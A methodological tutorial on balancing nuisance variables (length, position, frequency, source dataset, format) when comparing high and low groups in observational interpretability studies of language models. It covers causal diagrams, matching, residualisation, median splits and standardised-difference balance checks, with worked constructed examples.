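# Balancing nuisance variables in observational studies of model internals: matching, residualisation and standardised-difference thresholds

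## Why high and low groups can differ for the wrong reason

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents each token by a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Interpretability researchers study how these numbers relate to the model's behaviour. They often start by reducing the numbers to an internal measure, a single quantity for each prompt, token or feature. A feature is usually one element of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. The internal measure may be a statistic of the model's attention (the weights that set how much one token's vector draws on each of the others), the activation of one feature, or the score of a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations.

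The researchers then sort the units by the internal measure, cut the list at the median or into thirds, and compare the high group with the low group on an outcome. The outcome is whatever the claim is about, such as the accuracy of the model's answers, the time people take to read a word, or how well a short description captures a feature. But sorting by the internal measure also sorts, to some degree, by everything that correlates with it. If prompts with high probe scores tend to be long, the two groups differ in length, and length alone may produce the difference in the outcome.

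Studies of this kind are observational, meaning that researchers record the internal measure without changing it. The alternative is to intervene, as in activation patching, which *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes as replacing or corrupting a component's value during an otherwise normal run of the model and measuring how much the output changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals to illustrate the difference between the two kinds of evidence. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't establish that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

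*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes this point formally. Natural prompts reveal the model's response only along the variation in activations that those prompts generate. If an edit moves activations outside this range, the observational data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Balancing the groups therefore aims only to rule out particular rival explanations, and does not turn an observation into an intervention. It is still worth doing because interventions require many experiments and human annotation, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

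### Nuisance variables, confounders, mediators and colliders

In a made-up study of maths questions, the internal measure is the score of an "uncertainty" probe at the last token of the question, and the outcome is whether the model answers correctly.

A nuisance variable is one that is of no interest in itself but may differ between the groups and affect the outcome. Suppose two people grade the answers and one is stricter. The grader's strictness affects the marks but not the activations. Even so, the stricter grader may by chance grade more of the high group's answers.

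A confounder is a nuisance variable that influences both the internal measure and the outcome. Question length could be one, if long questions raise the probe score and are also harder. A larger sample tends to reduce chance imbalances, such as in which graders each group gets, but it does not remove an imbalance caused by a confounder.

A mediator lies on the path from the internal measure to the outcome. If uncertainty leads the model to write a longer solution, and the longer solution changes the chance of a right answer, then solution length is a mediator, and balancing the groups on it removes part of the relation under study. Token count can therefore be a confounder or a mediator depending on whether one counts the question's tokens or the answer's. (Interpretability papers often use "mediator" for an internal component between the model's input and its output, which is the same idea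 at a different place on the path.)

Balancing or filtering on a collider, a variable that both the internal measure and the outcome affect, can create an association between the two. Suppose the internal measure is uncertainty, which makes the model hedge, and users send a follow-up message when the model hedges or its answer is wrong. Among conversations with a follow-up, every answer without hedging is wrong, so low uncertainty is associated with error in this subset even if the two are unrelated in the full set.

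Such filters are easy to overlook. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared the geometry of a model's activations across three kinds of reasoning task, using only tasks the model answered correctly. Accuracy was 73.2% on one kind and 93.6% on another. Correctness plausibly depends on both the kind of task and the model's internal state, so selecting on it may introduce collider bias, though it is unclear whether this affected the results.

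### The usual nuisance variables

Eight candidate nuisance variables come up often: token count, position, word frequency, the text's log-probability, activation norm, source dataset, answer format and, when the units are features, firing frequency.

Token count matters because a longer text gives attention more positions to draw on and usually contains more of whatever is being counted. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) tests whether sentence embeddings (one vector per sentence) encode the number of propositions, or minimal units of meaning, in the sentence. Proposition count has a rank correlation of 0.749 with token count. With token count held fixed, two proposition counters, one based on parts of speech and one on predicates, proved to be proxies for length. The predictions of a linear probe on the embeddings still correlated with human counts at 0.40 to 0.49 after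 adjustment for length. The probe also correctly ordered pairs of equally long sentences by proposition count 67–71% of the time, against 50% by chance.

Position has its largest effect at the start of a text. In two open models, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found that the first token's activation vector was around 14 times as long as a typical later vector at the same layer. That first token is a fixed start marker that later tokens attend to. If a few such tokens end up in one group, the comparison partly measures position. Position can also affect the outcome. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that patching succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning than with later ones.

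Word frequency affects a model's embeddings because training updates the embedding of a common token far more often than that of a rare one. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that only the 100 or so most common words lose all trace of their random starting vectors, and that tokens gradually cluster by frequency rank. Frequent tokens also have shorter embedding vectors, a result from earlier work that *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) builds on. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links a few activation dimensions with outlying values to the prediction of frequent tokens. Setting these dimensions to zero makes the model predict such tokens less. Frequency also correlates with other properties. The study of vocabulary embeddings could not separate frequency from grammatical function, and *Many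 Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) matched its frequency bands on character length for a similar reason.

The log-probability of a text, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, measures how predictable the text is. It affects activations because the model computes its next-token prediction from the same vectors that a study reads. It does not necessarily confound a comparison between high and low groups, though. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) sorted words into thirds on surprisal (negative log-probability) and on extrapolation error, a measure of how far a word breaks the trajectory of the model's hidden states, with human reading time as the outcome. The two measures correlated at only 0.044, so sorting words on one barely sorted them on the other. Unsurprising words that broke the trajectory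 still took slightly longer to read, by 0.008 in log reading time, compared with 0.039 for surprising words that continued it.

Activation norm is the length of the activation vector. Many internal measures are the product of that vector with a fixed direction, so a longer vector pointing the same way gives a larger value. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that extremely large activations distort two standard measures, feature importance and reconstruction loss. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce the one dominant component accurately and still have a substantial error in the rest. The norm has little effect on some other measures. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), rescaling hidden states to unit length barely reduced probe accuracy, and probes that received only the norm stayed near chance.

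Source dataset and answer format are the hardest nuisance variables to separate from the label, because researchers often take each class from its own dataset. Sahoo and colleagues drew each reasoning type from a different benchmark. Their probe distinguished the reasoning types with 100% accuracy, but an identical probe did the same for the benchmarks, so we can't tell from either score whether the activations encode reasoning type or benchmark. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem for truth, which is confounded with style, topic and corpus frequency in natural text.

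The evidence for format is cleaner. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes to separate benchmark prompts from ordinary user prompts, a contrast that other researchers had read as a sign that models recognise when they are being evaluated. The user prompts were much shorter (a median of 113 characters against 248), so the study first matched the two sets on length. The probe then labelled 94.5% of user prompts "evaluation" when they were rewritten in benchmark format, and almost none when they were rewritten as academic prose. Training the probe on data in which format and context varied independently reduced the 94.5% to 7.2%.

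When the units are features, the counterpart of word frequency is firing frequency, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defines as the proportion of inputs on which a feature's activation reaches a fixed threshold. Typically 0.02–0.04% of an SAE's features fire on more than 90% of inputs, but in one extreme case the share was 10.18%. A feature that fires on nearly everything has a high average activation and is hard to describe, so firing frequency alone can make the internal measure correlate with an interpretability score.

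Adjusting for firing frequency has had different effects across studies. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found that features with on/off activations were more interpretable than continuous ones, but after a frequency adjustment the continuous ones were slightly more interpretable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), reweighting by frequency did not change the main results. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a protein model, reports that an early comparison of stable and unstable features showed no difference, because frequency matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no feature is interpretable.

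### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are constructed: they are made up for illustration and come from no experiment. Take 1,000 prompts and record three things for each: an internal measure S (say, a probe score), the logarithm of the prompt's token count L, and an outcome Y (say, a grader's score for the answer). Standardise all three, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let them be jointly normal. S and L correlate 0.6, Y and L correlate 0.5, and among prompts of the same length S has no relation to Y. Two equations generate such data:

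S = 0.6 L + 0.8 u

Y = 0.5 L + 0.87 v

L, u and v are independent standard normal variables, and 0.87 is the rounded square root of 0.75. S and Y share only L, so their correlation is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

If we split the prompts at the median of S, which is standard normal, the high group has a mean of √(2/π), about 0.80, and the low group has a mean of about −0.80. The groups therefore differ by about 1.60 on S. Since S and Y have a correlation of 0.3, the expected gap in Y is 0.3 × 1.60, or about 0.48 standard deviations. Length (L) accounts for all of this gap. The high group is longer by 0.6 × 1.60 = 0.96 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of length adds 0.5 to Y, which gives 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48.

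A significance test would not catch this. With 500 prompts in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.06, so the gap of 0.48 is nearly eight standard errors from zero. Adding prompts makes the spurious gap look more certain.

Real data can show a similar pattern. For five reasoning models, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a token-level score called TokenProbe correlates negatively with response length (−0.227 to −0.415) and positively with accuracy (0.197 to 0.367). By the product rule, length could fully account for the correlation with accuracy in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model if length and accuracy correlated at about −0.69, which is strong but possible. In the smallest DeepSeek-derived model, a linear effect of length can't be the whole explanation, because the required correlation is −1.27 and correlations can't go below −1.

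### From the worry to a procedure

Earlier probing studies used controls to detect scores that arise for the wrong reason. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word type a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A small neural-network probe scored 92.8% on this control task and 97.3% on real part-of-speech tagging. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on control datasets in which every example had, for instance, the same tense. Probes could still recover tense from these models about as well as from models trained on mixed tenses.

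Later work continues both approaches. The study of chain-of-thought hidden states assigns the same random label to all states at a given position, so a control probe can succeed only by recovering position. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares each probe score with a floor, the score obtained from a declared set of simple inputs.

To compare high and low groups, the researcher first chooses the nuisance variables and measures their balance, which is how similar their distributions are in the two groups. The usual measure is the standardised difference, the difference between the group means divided by a standard deviation. Where balance is poor, the researcher either matches, by selecting or pairing units so that the groups resemble each other, or residualises, by replacing a variable with the part that a regression on the nuisance variables does not predict. The researcher then applies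 the balance gate, a rule fixed in advance that allows the claim only if the balance statistics meet stated thresholds, and reports the balance figures beside the outcome, including when the groups fail the gate.

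## Choosing the nuisance variables and forming the groups

A researcher who balances the groups on every available variable will probably include some mediators and colliders. Statistical tests do not prevent this, because a confounder and a mediator can have exactly the same correlations with the internal measure and the outcome. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, therefore argues that researchers cannot choose the variables by a purely statistical rule and need some knowledge of what causes what. A causal diagram records that knowledge, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The researcher should draw it before looking at the outcomes.

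### Drawing the diagram

In the made-up maths study, question length has one arrow to the uncertainty probe's score and another to the correctness of the answer. These arrows create a second route between score and correctness, backwards from the score to length and then forwards to correctness. Balancing on length blocks this route.

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses small diagrams of this kind to show whether adjusting for one more variable reduces bias or adds it. Common causes are good controls, and so are variables on the route from an unmeasured common cause. For example, if the topic of a question affects the probe score only by making the question longer, balancing on length is enough, even if nobody recorded the topic.

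Mediators and the variables they affect are bad controls when the aim is to estimate the total effect. If uncertainty leads to longer solutions, which take the model more time to produce, then balancing on either solution length or time removes part of the effect of uncertainty.

Restricting the list to variables that precede the internal measure is a sensible start but isn't always safe. Suppose the maths questions come from a forum where clear writing and easy subject matter are unrelated, but both earn a question more upvotes. Clear writing also lowers the probe score, and easy subject matter makes right answers more likely. The upvotes precede everything the model does, but they are a collider. Among questions with equal upvotes, the clearly written ones tend to have harder subjects, so balancing on upvotes links the probe score to correctness through these two causes.

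A variable that affects only the outcome causes no bias, and adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise. But if a variable affects only the internal measure, adjusting for it increases any bias from unmeasured confounders. Suppose a stray space at the end of the prompt shifts the probe score and has no other influence on the answer. Balancing on it removes harmless variation in the score, so variation from an unmeasured confounder makes up a larger share of what remains.

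VanderWeele combines these points in a rule that doesn't require a full diagram. The researcher controls for every variable that causes the exposure (here, the internal measure), the outcome or both, except those known to affect the outcome only through the exposure. The researcher also controls for any variable that stands in for an unmeasured common cause.

The advice to leave out mediators changes if the question is about a direct effect, meaning the part of an effect that doesn't pass through a given mediator. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) examines such an effect. The study damages either a model's attention layers or its feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) and compares the resulting language symptoms. Damage can also change how much the model writes, so the study paired each feed-forward condition with the attention condition closest to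 it in mean word count. It describes this matched comparison as addressing a narrower question than the original one. The symptom profiles still differed by 3.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.03 to 5.57. However, the paired conditions remained 0.70 standard deviations apart on word count on average, so output length may explain some of the remaining difference.

Balancing on a mediator also requires assuming that no unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. If one does, the mediator is also a collider, and balancing on it introduces bias. This can happen even when researchers assign the damage themselves and the original comparison has no confounders.

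### A hard case: the log-probability of a response

Where the log-probability of the model's response belongs in the diagram depends on the details of the study, so being easy to compute is not enough reason to balance on it.

It may be a cause of the internal measure. Suppose the researcher reads the uncertainty probe after the response instead of before it. By then the response is part of the model's input, and an improbable sequence of tokens may itself raise the score. If improbable responses are also wrong more often, then log-probability is a confounder and belongs on the list. (Strictly, the cause is the choice of tokens, which the log-probability summarises.)

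If the researcher reads the probe at the last token of the question, before any response exists, the response's log-probability may be a result of the internal state the probe measures. A model in an uncertain state spreads its probability over more tokens, so its response gets a lower log-probability and is more likely to be wrong. Balancing on log-probability would remove much of the relation the study set out to measure. Log-probability belongs in the analysis only if the researcher wants to know whether the probe score predicts errors beyond what the output probabilities already predict, which is a direct-effect question.

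Question difficulty may instead be a common cause, raising the probe score and lowering the log-probability of the response without either affecting the other. Difficulty is then the variable to balance on, and the researcher could measure it by the share of other models that answer the question correctly. Without that measurement, log-probability can serve as a proxy. VanderWeele accepts proxies for unmeasured common causes but warns that adjusting for one does not always reduce the bias. Adjusting for log-probability can even add bias if it has two separate causes, one that also affects the probe score and another that also affects correctness, because it is then a collider, like the upvotes.

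Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with body mass index in studies of exercise and heart disease, since weight affects how much people exercise and exercise affects weight. VanderWeele suggests using body mass index from an earlier round of data collection, before the exercise being studied. Language models that generate text from left to right have a similar ordering, because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The log-probability of the question's tokens is fixed before the probe reading, so it cannot be a mediator. The log-probability of the response comes afterwards, so it cannot cause the reading, though it may still be a proxy for a cause. If doubt remains, the researcher can run the analysis with and without adjusting for the variable and state which causal diagram each version assumes.

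### When the nuisance variable and the label coincide

Sahoo and colleagues chose source dataset, number of answer options and response length as their nuisance variables. They gave the open model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for each type of reasoning: LogiQA 2.0 (logic problems) for deduction, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for induction, and αNLI (choosing the better explanation of two observations) for abduction. They recorded the activations at the last input token and trained a linear probe on each layer to identify the reasoning type. At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate on held-out questions in cross-validation.

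The paper then tested whether format could account for this. αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four, but a probe trained only on the two four-option benchmarks was still almost perfect, so option count is not the whole explanation. A classifier given only the option count scored 33.3%, which is chance for three equally large classes. A classifier that used the option count well would identify every αNLI question and guess between the other two benchmarks, scoring 66.7%. The paper takes the 33.3% as confirmation that option count is easy to exploit, but that reading is doubtful.

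In their main test, Sahoo and colleagues regressed the activations on source dataset, option count and response length, then trained new probes on the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% for both reasoning type and source dataset. They conclude that format explains the entire separation between reasoning types.

Their own list of limitations includes a caveat that undermines this conclusion. They point out that source labels can explain nearly all the variance in the activations, so the regression may have removed genuine signal along with format. In this dataset the problem is as severe as it could be. Every LogiQA question has the label "deductive", every ARC question "inductive" and every αNLI question "abductive", so the source labels are the reasoning labels under other names. A regression that includes them leaves residuals with the same mean, zero, in all three classes. A logistic-regression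 probe, the kind they used, cannot do better than chance on classes with equal means, because its best fit gives every input a weight of zero. (They used ridge regression, which shrinks its predictions slightly and so removes nearly all of the difference between the means.)

Suppose one neuron computed the reasoning type, with a value of 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction, and nothing in the activations depended on the benchmark. Source would still predict this neuron perfectly, so the residual would be zero and the probe would fall to chance. The same would happen if the model encoded the benchmark and nothing about reasoning, so the fall to chance isn't evidence for either hypothesis.

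Response length is also a questionable nuisance variable because it may be a result of what the activations encode. The model writes the response after the token whose activations are read.

The probe for source dataset is also perfect, which is better evidence that format could explain the result, but the model might also represent reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues suggest testing this by regressing out only option count and response length, or by probing for subtypes of reasoning within a single benchmark such as LogiQA.

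They also classified the model's written reasoning by its similarity to a description of each type, and the result matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. They treat this as only marginally above the 33.3% expected by chance and infer that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. With 750 questions, however, the gap is about five standard errors, and differences between the benchmarks could produce it as easily as differences in reasoning could.

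The other evidence comes from a steering test, which added a fixed vector to the activations while the model generated its answer. The vector pointed from the mean of one reasoning type to the mean of another. On questions the model had previously got wrong, it led to the right answer in 40.0% of cases, compared with 31.7% on average for 20 random vectors of the same size. The reported p-value of 0.286 corresponds to five of the 20 random vectors doing at least as well, since (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. But the test used at most 15 questions. With 15, the steering vector corrected six answers and the random vectors an average of just under five. A test this small could easily miss a real effect, so it only weakly supports the claim that the direction has no function.

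A different method of adjustment would not have helped, because adjusting for a variable means comparing units that share its value but differ in the quantity of interest, and the dataset contains no inductive LogiQA questions. Statisticians call the missing condition positivity. In *Balanced Twins* (2026), which estimates treatment effects from time series, positivity means that every individual has a non-zero probability of receiving the treatment and of not receiving it, given the confounder.

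Without positivity, matching finds no pairs, and regression has no unique solution. Suppose the average activation along some direction is 3 units higher for LogiQA than for ARC. An effect of 3 for reasoning type and 0 for source fits this perfectly, but so do 0 and 3, or 10 and −7. More questions from the same benchmarks would help estimate the sum of the two effects more precisely, but not how it splits between them. Ridge regression returns a single answer, but its penalty on large coefficients determines the split, not the data.

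Two variables that nearly coincide cause a milder version of the same problem. If they correlate at 0.95, the variance of each estimated coefficient is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, since 1/(1 − 0.95²) is 10.3. The estimate then depends on the few units in which the variables differ. The remedy is to collect data in which they vary separately, as Devbunova did with prompt format and evaluation context.

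### Median splits, outer thirds and the undivided measure

After choosing the nuisance variables, the researcher must decide whether to form high and low groups and, if so, how. Psychologists have debated this for decades, because they often divide people into high and low scorers on a questionnaire. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) conclude in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* that splitting a continuous measure in two is rarely defensible. If the measure and the outcome are jointly normal, a median split multiplies their correlation by 0.798. In one of their simulated samples, with 50 observations, a correlation of 0.30 (p = 0.03) fell to 0.21 (p = 0.15). They calculate that the loss of statistical power is equivalent to discarding about 36% of the sample.

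Comparing the outer thirds of the data and dropping the middle is more efficient than splitting at the median. *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third* (Gelman and Park, 2008) compares such designs with a linear regression on the undivided measure, defining efficiency as the variance of the regression estimate divided by the variance of the simpler estimate. For a normally distributed measure, a median split has an efficiency of 63%, while the best outer groups, with 27% of the data at each end, reach 81%. Gelman and Park recommend outer thirds or quarters as a summary for general readers, shown alongside the regression.

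The psychologist Gary McClelland objected even to this in a letter that Gelman (2015) published in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea*. He argued that outer groups become less efficient as the correlation gets stronger, though he considered the difference trivial for correlations below about 0.5. He also pointed out that researchers can estimate the difference between high and low groups by fitting the regression on the undivided measure and multiplying the slope by the distance between the two groups' means. In the constructed example of 1,000 prompts, the slope of the outcome Y on the internal measure S is 0.3 and the halves are 1.60 apart on S, which gives the gap of 0.48 seen earlier, with a smaller standard error. Gelman replied that he too prefers to model the continuous data and regards the grouping as a convenience.

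Splitting predictors reduces power, which leads researchers to miss real effects, and it can also create false ones when two predictors correlate. MacCallum and colleagues constructed a sample of 100 in which a regression gave the first predictor a standardised coefficient of 0.70 and the second a coefficient of 0.00. After they split both predictors at the median, the second had a significant effect (p = 0.02). They credit the explanation to Maxwell and Delaney, who showed in 1993 that such false positives come from bias, not sampling error, so a larger sample doesn't remove them.

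This matters here because the internal measure and the nuisance variable are correlated predictors. In the constructed example, S has no relation to Y among prompts of equal length. Suppose the researcher tries to control for length by splitting the prompts into a long half and a short half and comparing high S with low S within each. The gap in Y shrinks from 0.48 to 0.18. It doesn't reach zero because, within each half, the prompts with high S are still longer by 0.36 standard deviations of log length, and each standard deviation adds 0.5 to Y. With 1,000 prompts, the remaining gap is nearly three standard errors from zero.

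Keeping the internal measure undivided does not by itself prevent this. Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, show that an effect can be inflated even if only one of the two predictors is split. In the constructed data, the undivided S still has a correlation of 0.14 with Y after adjustment for a long/short label, though the correct value is zero. Splitting the nuisance variable is therefore worse than splitting the internal measure.

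Keeping only the outer groups on both variables also distorts the data by exaggerating any correlation between them. McClelland calculates that, for two normal predictors with a correlation of 0.5, keeping only the four extreme corners of a three-by-three grid raises the correlation to 0.7, whereas median splits on both reduce it to 0.33. In his simulation of an outcome that depended on only one predictor, keeping only the corners gave the other a spurious coefficient of 0.11.

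*The median split* (2015) argues that median splits are perfectly acceptable when the independent variables are uncorrelated. *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015) disputes the arguments for this position and reports technical errors in the simulations behind it. Even if the defence is correct, it doesn't apply here, because researchers balance on length when length correlates with the internal measure.

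Dividing the data into two groups also hides the shape of a relation. If accuracy is highest at middling probe scores and lower at either extreme, the high and low groups can have the same accuracy, and the researcher will report no relation. A scatter plot of the undivided data would show the pattern.

Choosing the cut point freely adds another risk. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 from a population with a correlation of 0.10, and in 41% of them a median split raised the sample correlation by chance. A researcher who tries several cuts and keeps the strongest result will therefore tend to select noise. Cut points taken from the data also make studies hard to compare, since the "high" half for one model may have lower scores than the "low" half for another.

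The best default is to leave both the internal measure and the nuisance variables ungrouped in the main analysis, and to use groups only for display or where the design requires them. For example, the budget may cover human annotation of only a few hundred units, and it is well spent on units from the two ends of the internal measure's range. If the data have a natural break, as when a sparse-autoencoder feature is exactly zero on most tokens, the groups can be split there. Otherwise, comparing the top and bottom thirds is better than a median split, provided that the researcher fixes the cut points before seeing the outcomes.

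### From a correlation to a standardised difference

Grouping also affects how large an imbalance looks. Researchers who don't split the measure report its correlation r with a nuisance variable, while those who form groups report a standardised difference, calculated here with the within-group standard deviation. For normal variables, one can be converted into the other.

Let S be the internal measure and L the nuisance variable, both standard normal, with correlation r. Splitting at the median of S gives the high group a mean S of k = √(2/π), about 0.80, and the low group a mean of −k. (A median split also multiplies a correlation by k.) Since L rises on average by r for each unit of S, the group means of L are rk and −rk, a gap of 2rk.

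The standard deviation takes one more step. The total variance of L is 1, and it consists of the variance between the groups and the variance within them. Both group means lie at a distance rk from the overall mean of zero, so the variance between the groups is r²k². That leaves 1 − r²k² within each group, and therefore

standardised difference = 2rk / √(1 − r²k²)

In the constructed example, r is 0.6 and the gap in length is 0.96, as before. The standard deviation within the groups is 0.88, so the standardised difference is 0.96/0.88 = 1.09.

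When the groups are the outer thirds of S, the mean of S in the upper third is 1.09 and its variance there is 0.28. The gap in L becomes 2 × 0.6 × 1.09 = 1.31. The variance of L within each group is 0.36 × 0.28 from S plus 0.64 unrelated to S, which totals 0.74. The standard deviation is therefore 0.86, and the standardised difference is 1.31 / 0.86 = 1.52.

| Correlation of the internal measure with the nuisance variable | Standardised difference, median split | Standardised difference, outer thirds |
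|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 1.09 | 1.52 |

The same data can thus look better or worse balanced depending on how the groups are cut. Comparing outer thirds instead of splitting at the median increases both the imbalance in length and the spurious gap in the outcome Y, which grows from 0.48 to 0.65 in the constructed example. Moving from outer thirds to a median split reduces the standardised difference but does not make S and L any less related.

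Solving the formula for r turns a limit on the standardised difference into a limit on the correlation. Under a median split, two commonly used limits, 0.10 and 0.25, correspond to correlations of about 0.06 and 0.16. A correlation of 0.16 between probe score and length is enough to reach the more lenient limit, though many researchers would dismiss it as negligible. The conversion assumes normal variables, so it works better with the logarithm of token counts than with raw counts, which usually have a long right tail.

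### Tokens, prompts and datasets as units

All of these calculations treat the units as independent, but tokens from the same prompt are not. They share a topic, a source and a style, and attention makes the activations at each token depend on the tokens before it. A study that takes 100 tokens from each of 200 prompts has 20,000 rows but much less information than 20,000 independent observations would provide.

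A standard formula roughly estimates the effective number of units as the number of rows divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tokens per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two tokens from the same prompt. With m = 100 and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 20,000 tokens count as about 1,800 independent units. For source dataset or prompt length, every token in a prompt has the same value, so ρ is 1 and the effective number of units falls to 200. A few prompts that happen to contribute many tokens to one group may therefore create an imbalance in source between the high and low groups.

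One solution is to average the internal measure over each prompt and treat the prompt as the unit. Another is to keep the tokens but calculate uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole prompts at random, with replacement, and recomputes the result each time. Some data have more than one kind of cluster. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well models can control a concept's activation when instructed to, and each of its measurements belongs to both a sentence and a concept. The study resamples its 50 sentences and, independently, its concepts in each of 2,000 rounds. It weights each measurement by the number of times its sentence was drawn multiplied by the number of times its concept was drawn. Similarly, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* resamples whole collections of patient speech and whole model variants when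 it compares models with people.

Researchers can also use the clustering by pairing high and low tokens from the same prompt. Both tokens then have the same source, topic and prompt length, so only token-level variables such as position and word frequency are left to balance. This works for outcomes that differ between tokens, such as reading time, but not for the correctness of an answer, which both tokens share.

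The unit to count depends on how general the claim is. Sahoo and colleagues used 750 questions, a reasonable number for describing how one model represents three particular benchmarks. A claim about deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in general would need several benchmarks of each type. The unit for that claim is the benchmark, and their study has one per type.

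## Measuring balance with the standardised difference

In a constructed study, prompts in the high group have a mean length of 84 tokens with a standard deviation of 30, and prompts in the low group have a mean of 66 with a standard deviation of 24. It is hard to say whether a gap of 18 tokens is large, or how it compares with a gap in log-probability or activation norm. Dividing by a standard deviation puts all of these on one scale:

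standardised difference = (mean of high group − mean of low group) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations in the high and low groups, so the denominator is the square root of the average of the two variances. It comes to √((900 + 576)/2) = 27.2 tokens, and the standardised difference is 18/27.2 = 0.66.

Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, interprets standardised differences in terms of overlap between the groups. If a variable is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a standardised difference of 0.1 means that 54% of the higher group lies above the median of the lower group, compared with 50% under perfect balance. At 0.66, the figure is about 75%.

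### Proportions and categories

For a yes/no variable, such as whether a prompt contains code, the mean is a proportion p and the variance is p(1 − p). The formula becomes

standardised difference = (p₁ − p₀) / √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / 2)

If 30% of the high group and 20% of the low group contain code (constructed figures again), this gives 0.10/0.43 = 0.23.

Some analysts leave proportions unstandardised. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a help page for the R package cobalt, explains that standardising is meant for comparing variables measured on different scales, and that the bias in an estimate is the same however the imbalance is expressed. The choice matters most for rare properties. A gap between 2% and 1% has a standardised difference of 0.08, while a gap between 50% and 49% has one of 0.02. Yet if the property lowers accuracy by 20 points, each of these one-point gaps creates a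 spurious accuracy gap of 0.2 points. Printing the raw proportions beside the standardised differences is therefore useful.

Balance on a variable with several categories, such as source dataset, can be measured in three ways. The simplest is to treat each category as a yes/no variable and report its standardised difference. Suppose the high group takes 50%, 30% and 20% of its prompts from sources A, B and C, and the low group takes 40%, 30% and 30%. The standardised differences are 0.20 for A, 0 for B and −0.23 for C.

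A multivariate version combines them into one number. The researcher drops one category, because the proportions sum to 1, and collects the remaining differences in a vector d. With V₁ and V₀ as the covariance matrices of the category indicators in the two groups, the combined standardised difference is

√(dᵀ ((V₁ + V₀)/2)⁻¹ d)

For the three sources this is 0.25, whichever category the researcher drops.

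The third option is Cramér's V, which is √(χ²/N) for a table with two groups, where χ² is the usual chi-squared statistic and N is the total number of units. For the same data V is 0.12. It is about half the combined standardised difference because it is on the scale of a correlation. When the groups are equal in size, the two are linked exactly by

combined standardised difference = 2V / √(1 − V²)

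A researcher who takes a limit of 0.10 meant for standardised differences and applies it to V is therefore allowing twice the imbalance. (V also tends to come out too high in small samples.)

With many categories, the standardised difference for each category can be small even when the overall imbalance is large. For example, if five of ten sources each supply 12% of the high group and 8% of the low group, and the other five have these percentages reversed, each source has a standardised difference of 0.13 in absolute value, but the combined figure is 0.41.

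### Which standard deviation goes underneath

Suppose the researcher matches the prompts on length. The matched groups have means of 75.2 and 73.0 tokens, and both have a standard deviation of 20, smaller than before because matching has discarded many of the longest and shortest prompts. Dividing the gap of 2.2 tokens by the original 27.2 gives 0.08, while dividing it by 20 gives 0.11, so the matched groups meet a limit of 0.10 only with the original denominator.

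The usual advice is to use the standard deviation from before matching, even when measuring balance after matching. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, recommends using the same standard deviation before and after matching but gives no reason. *Assessing Balance*, a guide to the R package MatchIt, explains that if the denominator changes, the standardised difference may change because of the spread rather than the means. Austin's formula uses the variances of the two groups but does not specify whether they come from before or after matching.

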